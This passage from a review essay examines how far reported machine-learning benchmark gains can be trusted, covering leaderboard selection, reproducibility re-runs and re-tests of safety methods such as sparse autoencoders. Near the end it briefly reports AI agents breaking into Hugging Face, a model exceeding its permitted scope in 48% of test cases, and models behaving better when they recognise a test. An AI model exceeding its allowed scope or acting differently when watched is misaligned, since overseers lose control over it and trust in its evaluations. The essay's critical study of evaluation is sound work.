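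Rankings are less stable across different benchmarks of the same skill. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked consistently across GSM8K and a close variant, but not across GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics questions. The GSM8K and MathQA rankings became much more similar when each model adapted to the task before the test. Some of the original differences between models therefore came from familiarity with a type of task rather than mathematical ability.

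### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two language models' scores determines how often one beats the other. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and an 11-point lead about 52%.

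Losing entries on this leaderboard could stay hidden. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few companies tested many unreleased variants of their models and did not have to publish every score. Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The audit found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

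The paper gives inconsistent estimates of how much a company could gain from this. Its summary puts the benefit at about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text reports about 50 points for 20 from the same simulation. In more informative experiments on the real leaderboard, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

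Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between variants. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also said that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. Its testing policy, it added, had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

Best-of-k reporting inflates scores by selecting the luckiest result, so Arena doesn't answer the objection by saying, correctly, that a 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary noise. The confidence intervals in the experiment imply a σ of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models with equally few votes would score about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes each, σ would be roughly 6 points and the best of 50 would score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure. Luck alone therefore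 probably adds tens of points at most, and far less than 100 for a model with thousands of votes.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes this luck from real differences between variants. If a company tests 27 variants and releases the one that users truly prefer, it has used the leaderboard to choose a better product. Its higher score is fair if the released version is the one it tested, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* says nobody guarantees this. Comparing two companies' methods by their scores would still be misleading if only one had tested 27 variants.

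As the note also argues, luck fades as new votes come in, but only gradually if the score combines old and new votes. A model that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 more. Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Counting only votes cast after the developer had made its choice would remove this bias altogether and work much like Kaggle's private test set. *The Leaderboard Illusion* instead recommends publishing every private score and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once.

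### How noisy papers can add up to real progress

A field can make real progress over several years even if many of its small gains are noise, partly because luck doesn't accumulate the way improvements do. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of 0.25 points, increasing the number of equally good attempts from 100 to 1,000 raises the expected best score by less than 0.2 points. Ten real improvements of one point each can add up to ten points if they still help when combined.

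If a published change helped only by luck, teams that adopt it will often see no benefit and drop it, while a useful change may become part of everyone's baseline. Liao and colleagues describe small adjustments that together raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established image classifier, by four points on ImageNet in 2018. That gain is about 40 times the run-to-run noise that Picard measured for a standard network on that benchmark. It also put the older network ahead of some newer and supposedly better ones, so a field can improve even when its papers credit the wrong changes.

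The top score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. That rise is far too large to be noise. Changes to the benchmark can't explain it either. Between those dates, the organisers corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, which left 31 unchanged. All models together had solved only three problems at launch, so they had solved less than 10% of the unchanged ones even if all three were among them.

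Two runs of an earlier model give a rough idea of the noise. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, published by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved only four both times. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 problems, or 3 percentage points, some of which may reflect differences in setup between the runs. The rise of more than 92 points is about 30 times that standard deviation.

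Access to the problems doesn't seem to explain the rise either. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, could see 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of these and 55% of the ones Epoch had kept back. If OpenAI had tuned the model to the problems it could see, the model should have done better on those.

The individual steps are less certain than the overall rise. The last step, from 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, is a difference of about three problems, though Astra solved one that no earlier model had. The overall rise also doesn't show which published methods helped, because it measures complete AI systems, which improve through more computing power and data as well as better methods.

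SWE-bench Verified has a similar mix of large progress and tiny differences at the top. Its leaders scored 79.2% in the February 2026 snapshot described earlier. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by September, the top score on another leaderboard was 97.00% and the third-placed model had 96.20%. The two leaderboards may run models differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 18-point rise. The 0.8-point gap between first and third place is four tasks out of 500.

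When results are this close, the winner is uncertain. *The Leaderboard Lottery* simulated leaderboards based on real language-model results and found that the top-ranked model was truly the best in at most 58% of cases, depending on the task. For many benchmarks, between 8 and 35 models could plausibly have been the best.

A ranking can hold up on new data even if many of the reported gains behind it are noise. Suppose researchers publish 20 methods in five generations of four. Each generation is truly two points better than the one before, while the four methods within a generation are equally good and are published in order of their scores, which differ only by noise. Of the 19 reported gains from one method to the next, four are real and 15 are noise. If someone then retrains and retests all 20 methods with σ at 0.25 points, methods from different generations will almost always keep their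 order, and those from the same generation will fall in random order. The old and new rankings will still have an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical.

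## Published methods tested again

New test data rarely expose a badly tuned baseline, so researchers have also retested the methods themselves. In an equal-conditions comparison, they run old and new methods on the same data and tune each with equal effort. In a mass re-run, people or AI agents check whether the published code from many papers produces the published numbers.

Equal-conditions comparisons are much better evidence about gains. Mass re-runs cover far more papers, but they mostly measure whether the published files work.

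### Old methods, properly tuned

In 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned several language models, which were then small networks that predicted the next word. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, two newer designs had published scores of 65.4 and 62.4. Melis and co-authors used an automated search to find good settings for the LSTM, a design from 1997, and the retuned LSTM scored 58.3. The same kind of search also improved the newer designs, but the LSTM stayed ahead. On this benchmark, the published gains over the LSTM had come from poor tuning of the LSTM.

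In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences for recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not always beat a well-tuned linear model.

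In 2020, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim did the same for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed more than twice the accuracy of decade-old methods. When Musgrave and co-authors gave every method the same network and searched for its settings in the same way, the improvement over the years was marginal.

Blalock and co-authors found it harder that year to compare methods for pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller. Of the 81 papers they collected, more than a quarter compared the new method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers also used so many different datasets, networks and measures that readers could not tell from them which method was best.

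These comparisons show that unequal effort can produce large gains as well as small ones. They are not evidence that anyone picked the best of several finished runs, because a team that tunes its own method for weeks and copies the baseline's score from an old paper will get the same result without hiding anything.

These retests also do not show how common the problem is. Researchers tend to retest a field because they already suspect it, and a retest in which every gain held up would be harder to publish than one in which a 20-year-old method won. Selective publication therefore affects retests too, but it favours those that find problems. Researchers must also judge what counts as "equal effort", since the method that wins after one trial may lose after ten.

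### Reasoning models evaluated again

Many teams take a small language model, train it further with reinforcement learning, and report a higher score on competition mathematics problems. A more recent comparison, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), re-evaluated a group of these models with the same software and hardware, using ten runs on the smaller tests.

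In the original evaluations, some teams averaged 64 answers per problem and others used only one, and the limit on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words). These choices matter because the tests are small. The 2024 AIME competition has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved the AIME score by up to 8 points, although some of that may have been leftover random variation.

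Under equal conditions, reinforcement learning produced much smaller gains than the original papers had reported. Several teams had started from a small model trained on the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and few if any of their gains were statistically significant. Reinforcement learning helped more when teams started from models that had not been trained on another model's answers, but the results often still fell short of ordinary instruction-trained versions of the same models. The models trained by reinforcement learning also did markedly worse on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one. Harder problems could explain part of that drop, but scores fell less for models trained on worked solutions, which suggests that some of the reinforcement-learning models had adapted to the 2024 problems.

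One argument in the paper is too harsh. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the improvements all lie within the range of scores that the original DeepSeek-based model gets in different runs. But an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, 20 of them will typically span about 22 points, while a difference between two ten-run averages is statistically significant once it reaches about 5.3 points. A real gain of 10 points could therefore easily fall inside the range. The lack of statistically significant gains is better evidence.

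Hochlehnert and colleagues also standardized only the evaluation. They tested models that the original teams had released, so any advantage from a lucky training run would remain. A comparison like the one by Melis and co-authors would require retraining every model, which takes far more computation.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a related problem in a May 2025 essay on incorrect baselines in this kind of research. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which cites the essay, examines how much of one type of gain comes from answer format. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems before extra training but writes 15 of those 50 answers in a form that the scoring program can't read. It scores 35. If training teaches it only the expected form, it will score 50, and the 15-point gain will look like better reasoning.

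### Thousands of papers and their code

AI agents have made it cheap enough to re-run papers in bulk. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part over 19 days. They submitted 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims, and an automated judge graded each claim. (The total probably counts a claim again for every team that tested it, since it works out at 16 claims per paper but about five per log.)

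The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim was judged false or contested. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because files were missing or the test was too small.

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, had its agents check all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for talks. Press accounts agree that the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers and more than 80% in eight, but differ on the total. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports 105 completed reproductions in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), whereas 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts 92 papers, those with at least five checkable claims. The figure of 92 is more specific and probably right, which would make the shares 37% and 9%. 程 describes the other 58 papers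 as impossible to reproduce, but the agents may have confirmed up to 40% of the claims in each.

According to 机器之心, agents typically reproduced 28–30% of a paper's claims. The figure rose to 42–50% when SAI excluded experiments that had not run, had stopped early or had needed better hardware. Unfinished experiments therefore accounted for a good part of the apparent failure.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl, an agent that compares a paper's claims with what its code does, without needing to run every experiment. They applied it to 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025. It could retrieve code for 87 of them and found 609 discrepancies, of which it rated 388 as medium or high severity. In just 8% of the papers, it found code for every result it tried to trace.

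Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial. That is good accuracy, but it doesn't show how many problems the agent missed. Most of the discrepancies were incomplete code or differences between a paper's description and its code. Either can undermine a result, but this kind of audit doesn't test whether a gain would appear again if the experiment were re-run.

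In *ReproBridge*, the most careful of these projects, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected 36 ICML 2026 papers with usable public code and had five people separately reproduce each of 1,463 main results with help from coding agents.

| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Re-runs matched the published score | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Re-runs gave a different score | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files or faulty code stopped the run | 186 | 12.7% |
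| Too much computing power or restricted access needed | 65 | 4.4% |

Only 15% of the results that ran disagreed with the paper. This is far better than SAI's figure, mainly because Wang and colleagues chose papers they had some prospect of reproducing and checked individual scores instead of broader claims.

### Why a failed re-run is weak evidence of selection

If a team reported its luckiest run, a re-run would usually score lower. But re-runs also fail for many other reasons, most of which have nothing to do with choosing among results.

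Missing files are the most obvious obstacle to retesting a published method. Only 104 of the 168 papers that SAI examined had public code, and four relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn. Results also depend on which files are available. In psychology, *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles when they started from the authors' final data, but only 28.4% of the same articles when they started from the raw data.

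Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The embrace of open science*, examined 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the proportion sharing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimated from this documentation, without running any code, that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%. Selective reporting could have become more common over the same decade without affecting that estimate.

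Re-runs are also often smaller than the original experiment. SAI estimates that repeating all the experiments in one paper would typically cost about $8,900, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive paper. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide that participants gave their agents, told the agents to attempt a reproduction even if the authors had released no code, and to label small-scale tests as toy versions. One participant concluded that an image-matching result "does not reproduce at reduced scale", but that might be true of any method that needs a lot of data.

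Another participant's log, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a language model on ten problems as a substitute for testing claims that would have required training a model. With extra attempts, the model solved none of the problems it had missed the first time. If extra attempts helped on one problem in ten, a test of ten problems would still show no benefit 35% of the time.

The agents also sometimes fail to reproduce sound results. Wang and colleagues gave four AI models the 1,029 results that people had already matched. With the original code, the agents succeeded 76.4% of the time on average, and the best model was 21.6 percentage points ahead of the worst. With tidier code, a working setup and written instructions, the average success rate rose to 92.6% and the gap shrank to 3.9 points.

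Different agents can also reach opposite verdicts on the same claim. Someone replying to a post by ProCreations, who was second on the Hugging Face leaderboard, rebuilt the results from public data and found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one log and falsified in another. Other participants had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified.

One of these disputes was over a mathematical claim about a range of values up to and including two-thirds. ProCreations tested two-thirds and found that the claim failed there. Another participant found that it held at four smaller values and attributed a miss near two-thirds to slow convergence. Testing the endpoint was the better experiment, but both verdicts were reasonable because the judge graded each log on the evidence in it.

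The scoring rules may have made such conflicts more likely. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a toy-scale reproduction and none for an inconclusive result. This gave participants a reason to reach a verdict, though not to prefer one over the other. They could also replace a paper's language model with a similar open one and earn full marks, provided the model was not the paper's main contribution.

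Even correct falsifications often concern problems other than selective reporting. Abid's confirmed examples include a flawed theorem, code that trained a model on a different objective from the one in the paper's theory, and padding tokens (filler added to make inputs the same length) that distorted an evaluation. Human reviewers found that some other falsifications were wrong. 程 describes a separate GPT-5-based checker that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of published AI papers, but more than half of the errors were in mathematics and formulas.

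A successful re-run is also weak evidence that nobody selected the result. Of the 1,029 matched results in ReproBridge, 398 required only evaluation, so a released model that had scored well by chance would have passed. Re-running code that fixes a lucky seed would also reproduce the lucky result.

Even retraining from scratch may not reveal a false gain, because a re-run has to allow for noise. Wang and colleagues count a published score as matched if it lies within r of the average of the five re-runs, where

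r = the larger of 3.04 × s and 1% of the average

and s is the standard deviation of the re-runs. Suppose five people re-ran the bird classifier and got the five scores from the earlier example, which average 91.8. Then 3.04 × s is 0.74 and 1% of the average is 0.92. Any published score from 90.9 to 92.7 would count as matched. The paper's 92.1 is well inside that range, although the average of the re-runs is exactly the baseline's score and the gain has vanished.

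This is a sensible rule for deciding whether code works, but it can't be used to test gains. Wang and colleagues did not intend it for that purpose, and they left baselines out of the collection.

### Gains that shrink

Stronger evidence would come from re-running both the new method and its baseline, then comparing the measured gain with the published one. If published gains were accurate, about half would be larger the second time and half smaller. If most were smaller, luck must have helped determine which results were published.

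The pattern of shrinkage could also suggest a cause. The table below uses the earlier model in which true gains average zero and have the same spread σ as the noise. It shows the average gain that many careful re-runs would find for each of four sizes of published gain.

| Published gain | One run with a filter | Repeating until ahead | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.25σ | −0.28σ | −0.45σ |
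| σ | 0.50σ | 0.09σ | −0.09σ |
| 2σ | 1.00σ | 0.77σ | 0.59σ |
| 3σ | 1.50σ | 1.38σ | 1.24σ |

When teams run each method once and publish only the wins, every gain shrinks by half when retested. When they report selectively, a gain of 3σ keeps more than 40% of its size, but a gain of 0.5σ becomes a loss on average. Finding that small gains disappear while large ones mostly survive would therefore be stronger evidence of selective reporting than finding that gains shrink overall.

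This pattern would not be proof either. If most new ideas are worse than the baseline, with true gains averaging −σ, single runs with a filter would reduce the four gains to −0.25σ, 0, 0.5σ and σ, which are hard to distinguish from the figures in the last two columns. Badly tuned baselines would produce a similar pattern, because fixing them lowers every gain by about the same amount and so eliminates the small ones first.

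To separate the effect of weak baselines, researchers could first re-run both methods with the original settings and new seeds, which would remove luck but leave the baseline as weak as before. They could then tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. If the reported gain shrank in the first step, the cause would be noise combined with selection or the publication filter. Any further shrinkage in the second step would come from unequal tuning.

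The ReproBridge data could already support a simpler check. For each paper, Wang and colleagues have a published score and five new runs, so they could count how often the published score beats the average of the new runs. Without selection, this would happen in about half of the papers. If every team had trained five models and reported the best, it would happen in about 93%, so 36 papers would be enough to detect the difference. However, a publication filter alone could raise the share to as much as 87%, so the check would detect bias without identifying its source. It would also have less power for papers that report averages over several seeds.

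The published totals from the Hugging Face challenge and SAI are counts of claims, so they can't show whether gains shrink. Hochlehnert and colleagues come closer because they found that gains from reinforcement learning were far smaller than originally reported. But they studied a fairly small group of models, and 30 competition problems are too few to compare how much small and large gains shrink.

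### How corrections get published

Researchers who find that a published gain has vanished can report it in the new reproducibility track at NeurIPS, where a well-documented failure to reproduce a result counts as much as a confirmation. The track grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018 as an exercise in which people picked a paper and tried to reproduce it. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, authors must first get their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the track's committee then checks only whether it is suitable.

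Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists the first edition's 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December. Four of the 16 examine just two original papers between them. The AuditOwl study won the best paper award. The authors chose what to reproduce and the committee looked for the best work, so the failure rate among these papers can't be used to estimate the rate in the field.

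Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a more confrontational approach in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They point out that the big conferences, unlike journals, have no editors who can withdraw a flawed paper after acceptance and no way to attach a correction, leaving corrections to the original authors. They doubt that better reviewing would solve the problem, because reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and serious errors often take longer to find.

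One of their examples concerns an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. A 2024 paper claimed that a new optimizer beat a widely used one, but another researcher found that the authors had tuned the older optimizer badly. He said publicly that the field would not value a paper about this, and he documented the problem only on Twitter, so readers of the original paper would have no easy way to learn that the comparison was unfair. In another example, Agarwal and co-authors showed in 2021 that many advances in reinforcement learning were not the improvements their authors had claimed. By then, some of the papers they examined were already six years old.

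Schaeffer and colleagues prefer the term "refutations" to "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. A weak baseline's low score, for example, will reproduce perfectly. They acknowledge that their evidence against the present system is largely anecdotal and that each story probably has another side. To keep critiques fair, they would include the criticised researchers in the review process.

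A track that accepted only refutations would create its own publication bias. If a team retested ten small gains and found that nine were real, it could publish only the tenth there, and anyone counting the track's papers would conclude that small gains never hold up. The NeurIPS track avoids this by accepting confirmations as well as critiques. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, the first three names on the proposal, won one of the track's Outstanding Paper awards for a critique of min-p sampling, a method for choosing a language model's next word.

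## How far to trust reported gains from safety methods

AI safety researchers often publish at the same conferences as the rest of the field, so they have the same reasons to want a method that beats its baseline. Their methods include ways to detect or prevent harmful output, protect private training data, and study what happens inside a model. Several of these methods have been carefully re-tested. The most detailed re-tests are of the sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting language models.

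### Simple methods against sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers don't specify what the entries should mean, but they hope that each one, called a feature, stands for a single concept, such as baseball. They could then monitor a feature to detect its concept, or increase the feature to steer the model's output toward that concept.

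*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for both steering and detection. It tested two layers in each of two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2, using 500 concepts per layer taken from the automatic labels of the SAEs' own features. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Detection was measured by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

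| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking for the concept in words) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' new method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

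Difference in means subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. This simple method beat the SAEs at both tasks, but most of the detection gap came from poor labels. When Wu and colleagues chose each SAE feature with the same labelled examples that the other methods used, the SAEs' AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The detection task may also have been too easy, since a method that only counts words scored 0.914.

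Choosing better features made no difference to steering. Difference in means steered better than the SAEs on 59% of concepts overall, but on only 52% at the deeper layer of the larger model, a lead that could be due to chance. Prompting beat the SAEs on 94.5% of concepts, too large a margin to be due to chance.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a model's activations. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, so they tried 113 datasets with few examples, lopsided classes or wrong labels, and eight whose test texts differed from the training texts.

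Their design guards against choosing the best method after seeing the test results. They imagined a practitioner who has five standard methods and uses whichever does best on validation data, then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would raise the test score. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce data or imbalanced classes, SAE probes did best on validation data more often but still brought no average improvement.

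Bricken and co-authors reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this result came from one dataset and a weak baseline. The SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. The baseline was weak because it did the same with raw activations, and the highest value of a single raw activation means little.

When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes the whole text and the baseline only the last token, the SAE win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text and learn how much weight to give each part. These percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60. If 46 is right, the better baseline removed about five of the nine wins.

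A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations. A safety monitor built on a feature like this could miss a dangerous request in another language.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also got a negative result using SAEs to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies and had helped build the Gemma SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. That makes the negative results more credible, because both researchers had reason to hope that SAEs would work, but it also means the two studies are not independent.

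Wrong labels in the test data can't explain the whole gap either, because a gap remains in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations whose true features are known. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974.

### How much the replies recovered

Defenders of SAEs objected that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) observed that some features respond to a concept in the text a model reads but have little effect on the text it writes. They turned each feature up once, checked whether this made the associated words more likely, and dropped those with little effect. Here are their results on the larger Gemma model, with some of the original AxBench scores.

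| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over the original results. But repeating the experiment without the filter produced 29% of the rise at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. They suggest that they may have drawn different instructions for the model, or that the judge's ratings were unstable.

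The other methods were not rerun, so the SAEs' lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 comes from comparing a new measurement with an old one. The filter also removed the concepts that the SAEs handled badly, while ReFT-r1's average still covers all 500. A fairer test would score ReFT-r1 again on the concepts that passed the filter.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) is better evidence that choosing features helps, because it compares the same SAEs' scores before and after selection. The average score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma model and from 0.142 to 0.289 on the larger one.

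In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. They matched features to tags, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the sites, the SAEs then came close to LoRA's AxBench score, but prompting was still better. Prompting also scored higher than before, probably because the new labels were simpler. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but Jørgensen and Hansen used its old score.

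These replies show that critics can test a method as unfairly as researchers test the baselines in their own papers. Wu and colleagues had acknowledged that poor labels partly explained their result, and later work confirmed that SAEs could do much better, but it did not overturn the finding that prompting outperformed them.

Prompting is also a hard baseline to beat, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But a weaker baseline, difference in means on ordinary activations, also beat sparse autoencoder (SAE) features by a wide margin. In a test of steering a model into a chosen language, difference in means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who discuss the test in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, warn that the two versions used different layers,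 so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

The best remaining argument for SAEs is that these tests measured performance on the wrong task. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all involve concepts researchers had already named, while many positive results come from using SAEs to find concepts nobody had thought to look for. A probe can't do that without labelled examples. The defence is reasonable and matters for safety because some dangerous behaviour may be unexpected. But a claim of discovery needs its own test, such as whether people find more real problems with an SAE than with another search method in the same time.

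### A privacy gain that came from the comparison

A model can reveal information about the data it learned from. In a membership inference attack, someone examines a trained model and guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. If half of the candidate records were, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and the attack advantage is

2 × (success rate − 50%)

so 0% means the attacker learns nothing and 100% means every guess is right.

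*Privacy for Free* (2022) proposed reducing this risk with dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller artificial one. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML. Its method had an attack advantage of 1.06%, with an uncertainty of 1.20, compared with 92.8% for a baseline trained on a random 1% of the data.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found that the two numbers came from different tests. The attacker had to classify every candidate record for the new method, but for the baseline saw only the records in the random 1% and an equal number that were not in the training data. A record that the model has trained on is much easier to recognise than one that was in the original dataset but that the model never saw.

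When Carlini and colleagues tested the baseline in the same way as the new method, its attack advantage was 1.6%. This reduced the gain from about 92 points to about half a point, which is smaller than the uncertainty. The original paper had mentioned the change of setting and had even reported that the new method did about as well as the baseline on the easier test, so nothing in this case suggests hidden runs or fraud. The reviewers who accepted the paper either missed this evidence against its main claim or didn't think it mattered.

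Training on the condensed data also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 59%, whereas ordinary models exceed 96%. An established method that adds noise during training and has a mathematical privacy guarantee had already reached 64% and 66% accuracy with an attack advantage below 0.8%.

Schaeffer and colleagues count this paper among several contested award winners. They also list machine-learning security as an area with misleading published conclusions. Some defences in that area have done far worse under stronger testing than first reported.

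### Safety scores that follow general capability

A real gain on a safety benchmark can have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely common safety scores track how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

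The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, both of which researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety.

With only 26 models, these figures are rough. For a correlation of 62%, the plausible range is about 30% to 80%. If a benchmark's correlation is high, its score can't show whether a safety technique contributed anything beyond general progress. The benchmark can still be useful, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents.

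The problem is worst in comparisons between models. When a team tests the same model with and without a safety method, capability stays nearly the same unless the method changes it. But when a company compares this year's model with last year's, capability has usually changed a great deal. Suppose a safety score tends to rise by 3 points for each unit of capability, and the new model is two units more capable. We would then expect a gain of 6 points without any new safety method.

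The 2024 models are far behind current ones, so the exact correlations may have changed. Newer, more capable models can also recognise a test and may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Their scores can then rise while their everyday behaviour stays the same, which such a correlation would not show.

### Rare failures, imperfect judges and worst cases

A safety failure that happens once in a thousand times may be the only thing that matters, although one more error in a thousand would make an image classifier only slightly worse. A test of ordinary size will contain very few examples of such a rare failure. Distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 3.2% rate with 80% power takes about 8,500 prompts for each method, and many safety tests use a few hundred.

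A safety test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether its models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Noise can't explain a fall that large in a test of any reasonable size. But when a test finds no failures in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 100 cases that would be 3%, which is a lot of failures for a model that performs millions of tasks. The 3/n limit also applies only to situations like the ones in the test.

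Safety researchers often use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, which adds to the limits on judge-scored benchmarks described earlier. When harmful answers are rare, false alarms become important. Suppose 4% of answers are harmful, and the judge recognises 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is

0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 5.5%

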